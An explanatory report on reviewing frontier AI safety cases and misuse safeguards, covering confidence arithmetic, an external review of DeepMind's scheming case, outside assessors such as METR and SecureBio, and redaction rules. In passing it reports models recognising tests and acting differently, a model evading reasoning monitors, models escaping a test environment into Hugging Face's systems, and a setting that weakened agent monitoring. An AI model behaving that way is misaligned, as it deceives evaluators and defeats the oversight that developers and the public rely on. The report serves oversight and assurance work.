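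The reviewers can then judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. When an argument requires several independent claims to all be true, the confidence in it is the product of the confidence in each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines part of a cyber safety case that has only seven components, and reviewers would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

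The same arithmetic shows that reviewers should focus on the weakest claims. If a developer has 99% confidence in each of six claims and 80% in a seventh, its overall confidence is about 75%. Proving the six strong claims beyond doubt would raise this only to 80%, while raising confidence in the weak one to 95% would bring it to 89%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also recommends considering how likely each defeater is to hold up and how much work it would take to resolve.

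Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a conclusion justified if the developer has examined the remaining doubts and made a conscious decision about each. The record should therefore include the doubts the developer accepted as well as those it resolved. A developer that knew its red team had never tested the business interface, and released the product without considering this, would not meet the standard even if the interface later proved safe.

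When a developer answers a defeater, confidence in the argument could return to its earlier level, or it could rise because the argument has survived a challenge. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves the question open. A failed challenge, like a failed jailbreak attempt, is stronger evidence if the person who made it was skilled and had enough time.

### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

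*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) is one of the few outside reviews of an AI company's safety case. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Although that safety case concerns a model's own behaviour rather than misuse, the review's method can serve as a precedent for reviewing misuse safeguards.

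Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, or four months of one person's work. Between them they had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and testing AI models. They worked mainly from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the safety case independently and wrote down any doubts, so that group discussion would not influence them. The team then tried to work out what DeepMind was claiming and which decision the claim supported. This took considerable work because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant its own offices or all of Google. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve a release or had written it as research.

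Two team members checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm and compared it with DeepMind's assumptions. It looked for historical counterexamples to important premises. For example, DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024.

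The two reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the tests, but only weak support for DeepMind's conclusion that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They found the exercise valuable, although its results were not directly useful.

Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are meant to show that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that the model will cause harm. The last column of the table gives a version of each for misuse safeguards.

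| Counter-case | Example of the criticism | Similar question about misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind relies too much on its tests | Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness check essentially the same ability | Do the tests share requests, attack techniques or a grader? |
| DeepMind relies too much on human oversight | The safety case does not specify who can intervene or how quickly | Who reads flagged conversations, and how soon can they ban a user? |
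| DeepMind tests the model but gives no evidence about how the company works | Nothing shows that the company controls changes to the model after testing | How does the developer know that the tested classifiers are running on every route? |

Barrett and colleagues report no reply from DeepMind to these criticisms, so readers cannot tell which objections DeepMind could have answered. They describe their review as only a first response to a published safety case.

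Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that it does not limit what they look for. Reviewers in close contact with a developer can reject an obviously incomplete case early and ask for what is missing. Developers should state which parts of their argument are weakest, what evidence would overturn it, and how long it will remain valid. Barrett and colleagues also want the company, not individual employees, to be the author of a safety case, because the company is responsible for the release and because people can find it uncomfortable to give or receive criticism.

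The review shows that a small team can find important gaps from public documents, but it is weaker evidence for the structured method. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading, and those with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. Bloomfield co-developed the method and Barrett led an earlier study that recommended it, so the review is not an independent test of the method. The team also judged DeepMind's paper by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be too strict if DeepMind meant the paper only as research.

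### A misuse example: models that recognise tests

Clymer and colleagues' example safety case includes the claim that the model behaves in tests as it does after release. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in a commentary by Mowshowitz, reported that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If the chat model in the example can also recognise tests, a reviewer could raise this as an undercutting defeater, which would make a good test result less convincing without showing that the safeguards are weak.

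A model that recognises a test might refuse more requests than it would from real users, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. It might instead help more freely because it believes nothing is at stake, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. Either would make the claim false, so the reviewer doesn't need to know which is more likely.

The best reply is that misuse tests can be much more realistic than tests for scheming. To test for scheming, researchers have to construct a situation in which the model could secretly misbehave, and the model may detect that it is artificial. Misuse starts with the user, so a tester can do exactly what an attacker would do. If the tester uses an ordinary account on the public website and sends the same messages as a novice, the model has no information that distinguishes the two. If it refuses the tester because the conversation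 looks like a test, it will also refuse a novice whose conversation looks the same.

The developer can also test the classifiers around a version of the model that answers everything, so that the result doesn't depend on the model's refusals. Suppose the released model refuses 90% of attacks in tests but only 60% of the same attacks from real users, and the classifiers independently miss 5%. Testing the released model would lead the developer to expect 0.5% of attacks to succeed, but the real figure would be 2%. With the version that answers everything, about 5% would succeed. If the safeguards meet the requirement even at that rate, a lower refusal rate outside tests doesn't matter for these attacks.

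This reply does not cover all the evidence in the safety case. The developer also needs capability tests to estimate how much the model would help a novice without safeguards, and a model that recognises those tests might hide some of its ability even if its refusal training is removed. Fixed prompt sets and automated attacks are also easier to recognise than a skilled human tester, so the refusal rates measured with them remain in doubt. Even a good tester may not reproduce the months of ordinary conversation that could come before a real attacker's first dangerous request.

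A developer can read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but finding none is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. The same system card found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The chat model's developer could record the doubt as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | The model behaves in tests as it does after release |
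| Defeater | The model may recognise tests and act differently |
| Reply | Human testers used ordinary accounts, and the classifiers met the requirement around a version that answers everything |
| Remaining doubt | Capability tests may understate the help that the model could give |
| Effect on the argument | Use a higher estimate of the model's ability when calculating risk |
| Who accepted the doubt | The executive responsible for the release |
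| Reconsider if | Real users get better answers than the tests predicted, or a new model recognises tests more often |

The doubt matters less if the developer already assumes that an unprotected model would help a novice a great deal. It matters more if the developer uses low test scores to rule out a type of attacker or a route to harm, because the developer may then have no safeguards against the danger it ruled out.

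### Who should play the adversary

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends several rounds of criticism by people progressively further from the safety case's authors. The authors first criticise their own work, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking what the most likely reason is. Colleagues who did not help write the case then look for further defeaters, and outsiders do so last. The authors revise the case after each round so that outsiders don't spend time on errors an employee could have found.

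Employees know details that a published safety case may leave out, such as which filters run on which product and which tests the team had to shorten. As with red teaming, employees may also hesitate to delay a launch. Outsiders are less likely to share the company's assumptions, but how much they can find depends on their independence and access. The Nimrod safety case failed even though an independent adviser was involved.

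*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares a safety case's authors and critics to the defence and prosecution in a trial, whose opposing biases largely correct each other. The comparison is helpful but leaves out the judge. In many companies, the executive who decides between the two sides also wants to release the product. The developer could reduce this problem by letting the critics state their unresolved objections in the safety case in their own words.

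AI models could review a safety case much faster than people. In the same study, 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played experts from different fields and estimated probabilities over several rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, their estimates were better calibrated than those of the people on a forecasting website. The copies then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters to a cyber safety case was to hold up, and seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%. Estimates for the same defeater typically varied by four to seven percentage points between runs, so the estimates give little help in deciding which of the seven to investigate first. Fifty copies of one model are also likely to share its mistakes, even when they play different roles.

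GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and a current one might do better. A model that is bad at estimating how likely a defeater is to hold up could also still be useful for finding defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends automatic searches for defeaters as one aid to authors. For now, a developer can reasonably ask models to suggest defeaters but should leave it to people to dismiss them, because a mistaken dismissal could leave a dangerous gap in the argument, while a mistaken suggestion only wastes some of an expert's time.

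The developer can measure how good any reviewer is, human or AI, by planting mistakes in a copy of the safety case. Suppose a reviewer finds six of ten planted mistakes and 12 real ones. If the real mistakes are about as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 20 real mistakes, and the reviewer missed eight. The real mistakes may be harder to find, since whoever planted the others could only use mistakes they had thought of, so eight is better treated as a minimum.

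### Whether review changes decisions

There is good evidence that reviewers find problems that authors miss. In one example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch a missile by accident. One person involved thought it helped that the reviewers were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

It is harder to show that review leads to safer decisions. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there have been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and nobody can easily prove that a safety case prevented one. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore safety-case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. This supports writing safety cases under a regulator,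 but it does not separate the effect of adversarial review from that of writing the case.

There is even less evidence for AI. Barrett and colleagues do not report that DeepMind changed its safety case or any decision. Their review appeared about eleven months after the safety case, which was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for only four months, so the review could influence only later cases. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra did lead OpenAI to change the model before release, but SecureBio had tested the safeguards rather than OpenAI's reasoning.

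Developers could produce better evidence by recording whether each defeater led them to change a claim, a safeguard or the release date, or whether they accepted the doubt. They would also have to schedule the review before the release decision. Barrett and colleagues needed three months for a single round and leave open whether a review could be faster. A developer that allows only a week before release will probably have time to correct the wording of its safety case, but not to repeat a red-team test that covered the wrong product.

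## Assessment by independent third parties

Outsiders can review a developer's argument, as Barrett and colleagues did with Google DeepMind's safety case. They can also attack the developer's safeguards or provide skills that its staff lack. The Frontier Model Forum calls these functions confirmation, robustness and supplementation, respectively.

### What outsiders can add

In confirmation, assessors check the developer's work, for instance by repeating a test. This can uncover a scoring error or show that slightly rewording the prompts changes a result. Repeating everything would take too many resources, so assessors usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model.

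A repeated test misses whatever the original missed, including any successful attacks that the automatic grader fails to recognise. A review of the method can find this problem because the reviewer checks whether the grader recognises dangerous answers. The Forum considers such reviews most valuable while the developer can still change the test. Reviewers who see only the plan for a test cannot find mistakes in how the staff carried it out.

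Assessors use their own methods so that their errors are less likely to coincide with the developer's. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological classifiers and found a weakness in the model. The Forum suggests telling testers about known weaknesses so that they don't spend time rediscovering them. However, this also influences where they look, so a developer with two outside teams could tell only one of them.

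Supplementation means outsiders help the developer produce its own evidence. The developer may have nobody who can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a virus, and some knowledge about weapons is classified. According to *SecureBio*, a profile of the organisation, SecureBio co-developed several of the automated biology tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. This help can improve a developer's tests, but it isn't an independent check on them. If SecureBio later reviewed the same tests, it would partly be reviewing its own work.

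For the chat model, the different kinds of work would close different gaps:

| Work by outsiders | Gap it could close | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | The developer made a mistake in running or scoring it | Attacks that the test never included |
| Reviewing the method | The test questions are not what a novice would ask | Mistakes in running the test |
| Reviewing the whole argument | No evidence covers the business interface | New jailbreaks |
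| Testing by other methods | The developer's red team overlooked a type of attack | Products that the testers cannot access |
| Supplying expertise | Nobody on the staff can judge the biology | Errors that the experts share with the developer |

### Access, time and expertise

Outsiders who rely on published documents can check only part of a developer's evidence. The research group Epoch AI examined the evaluations that developers use to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Benchmarks, which are sets of automatically graded questions, made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI could clearly interpret only the benchmark results, because the companies had published too little about their other evaluations.

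A cooperative developer can provide much more. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But even a well-informed employee may not know that a safeguard is broken, so it also helps if assessors can examine the systems directly.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses. In one of them, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor that activity. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

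A single setting also caused the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers. METR's March assessment took place during the gap, but it covered the monitoring of agents, not the platforms where contractors give feedback. Deep access doesn't help much with systems outside the assessment's scope. Assessors of misuse safeguards should therefore help set the scope, and should begin by asking for a list of every way to access the model.

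Lack of time can also weaken an assessment. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

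Assessing biological safeguards requires skill in jailbreaking, to get detailed answers out of the model, and knowledge of a field such as virology, to judge whether those answers would work in a laboratory. Few people have both, so an assessor usually needs a team. The Forum notes that few organisations can do this work.

Assessors also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models and later systematically probed METR's public systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues argue that giving assessors sensitive access is safer when they work in the developer's offices on its computers, because the developer doesn't have to send credentials over the internet.

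### Payment, publication and the duty to respond

An assessor that needs a developer's money has a reason to please the developer. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments but never accepts funding that depends on the results. In its public reports, it discloses any funding and which versions of the model it could test. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic does not pay for METR's current work at the company. Most assessors probably could not afford to work this way, but METR can because it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months.

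The developer's choice of assessor matters as much as payment. Suppose the chat model's safeguards are inadequate, and any qualified assessor has an 80% chance of noticing. A developer that commits to one assessor in advance has a 20% chance of getting a mistakenly favourable report. If it can privately consult five assessors who err independently, and publish the report it likes best, the chance of at least one favourable report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, and that people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer.

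A developer that can block publication of reviews can select which results readers see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, readers cannot tell whether it blocked other reviews.

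Under newer terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can still redact them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions were important. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence.

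An assessor who has read the private version of a report can at least tell the public whether the published version is misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's work, gives the example of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded this factor. A reviewer of misuse safeguards could likewise compare public and private estimates of, for example, how long a jailbreak keeps working.

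The limits on METR's work in 2026 varied considerably:

| Subject of METR's work | What METR could examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents (March) | Part of the monitoring system | One person for three weeks |
| OpenAI's security incident (July and August) | Records of what the agents did | Six days, and no access to the model involved |
| Anthropic's claims about misaligned models (October) | The internal Risk Report | No other evidence, and Anthropic had a veto |
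| Acceleration of Anthropic's research (November) | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Even a thorough assessment may change nothing if the developer can ignore it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the criticism seems to have led to changes in the text. OpenAI went further in response to SecureBio and changed the model itself.

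Charnock and colleagues would require developers to respond to evaluators' findings. A senior employee would be accountable for reviewing them, and the developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. If the developer left a serious concern unresolved, the evaluators would take it to the board or another oversight body.

### How much outsiders should see

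The Forum, whose members are AI developers, holds that outside assessment complements a company's internal processes but does not replace them, because employees know their systems best. It thinks outside assessment is especially valuable when a model approaches a dangerous threshold or the safeguards are new. It thinks a limited check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any threshold. The Forum also advises giving assessors only the information they need.

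Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of developers that check their own work, and that publishing more information cannot solve the problem because many important details have to stay confidential. They propose audits in which experts with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, since a sound test of one component can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the overall risk.

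Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for third-party audits of AI companies. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

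In the running example, a level 1 audit might show that the website's classifiers withstood a skilled attack. An auditor would probably need level 2's broader access to check that the classifiers run on every route to the chat model. Neither level could rule out that the developer was hiding a route.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. If the chat model's developer replaced a classifier, for example, the finding would not count until an auditor had checked the new classifier. This would prevent a developer from citing an assessment of safeguards it no longer uses.

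Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees who assess risks. The evaluators would stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They would get any further information they requested unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. The Forum, by contrast, would have developers share only what is necessary.

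The proposal mainly concerns how developers use AI internally. Charnock and colleagues consider three areas essential: monitoring of internal AI agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment. They do not include misuse by customers, although they think embedded assessments should eventually cover more areas.

They acknowledge that developers may worry about leaks of trade secrets, embarrassing findings and staff time. To address the worry about embarrassing findings, they mention one option, a clause that lets a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would work much like a veto, because the developer could withdraw from any assessment that went badly, and it would conflict with their own recommendation that evaluators keep editorial control.

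Both sides of this debate have a stake in its outcome. Developers may benefit from lighter scrutiny, and some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR or Apollo Research, which assess AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits. But much of the disagreement goes away once a developer specifies which claim it wants an outsider to check. A red team with ordinary accounts can test whether novices can get past the safeguards on the public website. An outsider would need to look inside the company to verify that every route to the model has safeguards.

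### Governments, private testers and evaluators inside companies

Government institutes were among the first outsiders to test safeguards before release. According to the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested the biology capabilities and safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Center considers the results alarming in both areas. The British institute later found that it could jailbreak every system it tested, which is still some of the strongest outside evidence about misuse safeguards. Government testers do not depend on developers for money and may have access to classified knowledge about weapons, but they need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

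Private testers have recently had unusually deep access, but mainly to study risks other than misuse. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge. The answer has little bearing on whether a customer could get a model's help with a weapon.

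In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). A month later, six METR employees had moved in. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, also reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. IT之家 notes that critics see possible conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation. OpenAI's chief executive had committed to similar access, but the company had not yet published a plan.

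Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's work will include testing safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If Anthropic cites Accenture's results to argue that its safeguards are sufficient, it should explain why this income does not compromise Accenture's judgement.

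Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The evaluators' presence alone is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked the misuse safeguards. A developer that wants to use their work as evidence has to state what they examined.

### External review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also sets rules for outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It requires a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

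The policy defines "highly capable" by how much a model can automate AI research, so a model could be very dangerous in the hands of a biological attacker without triggering a mandatory review. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its decisions can be disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

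The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Trust this power and the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A review the Trust requests can be private, so the public might never learn the result.

Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can be misleading. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. They receive the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company treated them.

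These terms meet several of the conditions for a useful assessment, but the reviewers' comments may arrive after the company's leaders have made their decisions. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It intends to work towards completing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, but has not committed to doing so. Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a model may be on sale for months before anyone reviews the argument for its safeguards.

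The rules do not require Anthropic to answer its reviewers or act on their recommendations. Anthropic can also divide a report among several reviewers so that biologists assess the biology, but they might all miss a problem that falls between two sections. A separate outside review checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its safeguards were good enough.

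In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund criticised an earlier version of these rules because it required independent review only under narrow conditions. They objected that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. The Trust's new power partly answers this criticism, but only if the Trust uses it. thezvi notes that the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report, even though the report disclosed the gap in the biological classifiers.

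METR's reviews of the August report cover misaligned models and automated research, not chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has assessed a recent Anthropic Risk Report using non-public data and Anthropic's answers to follow-up questions. Since SecureBio specialises in biosecurity, this is probably the closest anyone has come to an outside review of Anthropic's misuse claims. Anthropic disclosed no similar assessment of chemical and biological risks when it released Mythos 5.1, although it gave outsiders a near-final version to test for other dangers. The Trust could request a review of the biological section of the next Risk Report without changing the policy.

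## What is published, what is withheld and what the law requires

Most people who rely on a developer's safeguards, including customers, officials and researchers, see only a public summary of the sufficiency argument, usually in the report released with a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders need detailed evidence to avoid too much caution as well as too little. It adds that staff often test models under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. Outsiders can catch those mistakes only if the report describes the tests.

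### What a public summary has to contain

A summary should tell readers exactly what the developer claims and give them enough evidence to doubt it. For the chat model in the running example, it might contain the following, with invented figures taken from the earlier risk estimate:

| Item | What the summary might state | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The model adds fewer than 0.05 successful attacks a year | Whether the standard is strict enough |
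| Actors | Lone novices with less than $30,000, but not trained biologists or groups | Whom the claim leaves out |
| Types of evidence | Fixed prompts, a human red team and a bug bounty, with biologists checking a sample of the grades | Whether the sources share a weakness |
| Test effort | Total hours, hours spent by the best tester, dates and versions | Whether testers tried as hard as an attacker would |
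| Result without safeguards | A novice needs 20 days instead of 90 | How much depends on the safeguards |
| Result with safeguards | A novice needs 60 days, which adds 0.043 attacks a year, but the model fails if attackers persist slightly longer than assumed | How close the model is to the limit |
| Known gaps | Nobody has tested the business interface | Where the conclusion does not apply |
| Reviewers | Who they were, what they saw, who paid them, and their unresolved objections in their own words | Whether anyone independent agrees |

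McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM checklist for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but some further questions in it also suit safeguards: what result would have falsified the developer's conclusion, whether the developer wrote this down in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. GovAI would add how often the safeguards block harmless requests, and how well the model performs once someone has got past them.

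A fairly detailed report allows outsiders to make substantive criticisms. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic, on the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace the rare experts on novel weapons. But they noted that Anthropic's judgement relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also noted that in one automated test, the human participants had two to three hours, at wages the reviewers put at $150 to $250 an hour, while the model was allowed a million tokens, worth about $50. They suspected that the test understated the model's ability, but needed more information to be certain.

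### Publish by default, or only what is clearly safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a research nonprofit, recommends that documentation about misuse risk be public by default. The developer would first check whether any of it is dangerous, and share the dangerous parts only with groups such as regulators, auditors and security experts.

McCaslin and colleagues argue for openness using examples from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show why a company's assurance is poor evidence when nobody can check it, although they do not establish that AI developers are hiding anything similar.

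The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* starts from the opposite presumption. Developers would share information more widely only when they are highly confident that it won't help attackers or draw their attention to a threat. The Forum sorts information into three tiers:

- The public sees the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations.
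- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also see detailed threat models and methods.
- Only those responsible for managing the risk see specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets.

The Forum would let some information move to a wider audience later. A developer could share a weakness after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The time limit matters because a developer that shares weaknesses only after fixing them could keep its worst failures private indefinitely.

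The two approaches differ most once a model becomes dangerous. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability, but it accepts that researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level if tests show that the model has crossed a threshold. Developers need misuse safeguards mainly for models that have crossed a threshold or might have, so applying this rule to arguments that safeguards are sufficient could give the public a conclusion and almost nothing to check it with.

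Developers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing how well the safeguards held and withholding how testers got past them. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that each successful participant in its public challenge had needed at least 33 hours. That figure helps readers assess the safeguards without giving attackers a technique. The wording of a jailbreak or the exact score at which a classifier blocks a request would help an attacker much more, and most readers can judge the argument without such details.

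Known gaps are harder to handle. If the chat model's developer announces that nobody has tested the business interface, attackers learn where to try first. The developer could test or restrict the interface before publishing. If it does neither, it has a safety reason to keep the gap secret, but the gap is also a reason to doubt that it should have released the product.

A developer may withhold details to protect trade secrets as well as for safety, since a rival might learn something from the design of a classifier even if an attacker would not. The developer should say whether it removed a passage for commercial or safety reasons, because a reader may reasonably accept one reason and not the other.

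### Anthropic's rules on redaction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons to redact a Risk Report, and allows other reasons too. Anthropic promises to minimise redactions, and since July 2026 it has also promised to disclose that each one exists. It aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general.

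Employees provide one check on these decisions. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version is misleading. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report. They now receive a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic considers some information too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows.

External review provides a stronger check. When Anthropic has a Risk Report externally reviewed under the policy, it asks the reviewer to comment on the redactions without revealing what they conceal. The reviewer describes the general scope of the redactions, judges whether the public reasons for them are sound, and considers whether they balance the company's interests fairly against the public's. The reviewer also states whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement with the report. This last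 comment is the most useful to readers, because the number of redactions doesn't show whether one of them hides the report's weakest point. But the policy rarely requires such a review.

Reviewers have reached different conclusions about Anthropic's redactions. METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by models and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 redacted one incident completely. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had used its model Mythos 5, with access to internal documents, to check the draft for omissions and excessive redactions. The 24-minute review rated the incident among the most informative about model alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published this criticism but not the incident, so readers at least learned that the redaction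 mattered, although a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

How a developer marks a redaction also affects what readers learn. One entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report reads only "Appendix redacted". For the chat model, a better note would be: "We removed two paragraphs on classifier settings. Our outside reviewer read them and found that they do not change the conclusion."

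McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for sensitive test details, in which the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. SecureBio prefers to publish its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

The reliability of these statements depends on how much access the evaluators had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades what developers could disclose to outside evaluators, from only assertions about the company's internal tests at the lowest level to the full test reports, red-teaming transcripts and analysis of how well the safeguards work at the highest. An evaluator with only the assertions could not judge whether a redacted summary is fair.

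### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish two sets of results. The first shows what a model can do without safeguards, and so how much harm it could do if somebody bypassed them or stole the model. The second shows whether the safeguards work, including under attack. At the time, most of the companies examined reported only one of the two, but OpenAI reported both for its model o1.

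They illustrated the argument with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
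|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The first column of results alone makes GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous, while the second alone puts o1 in the same group as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 had more knowledge and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept and chose its risk thresholds arbitrarily.

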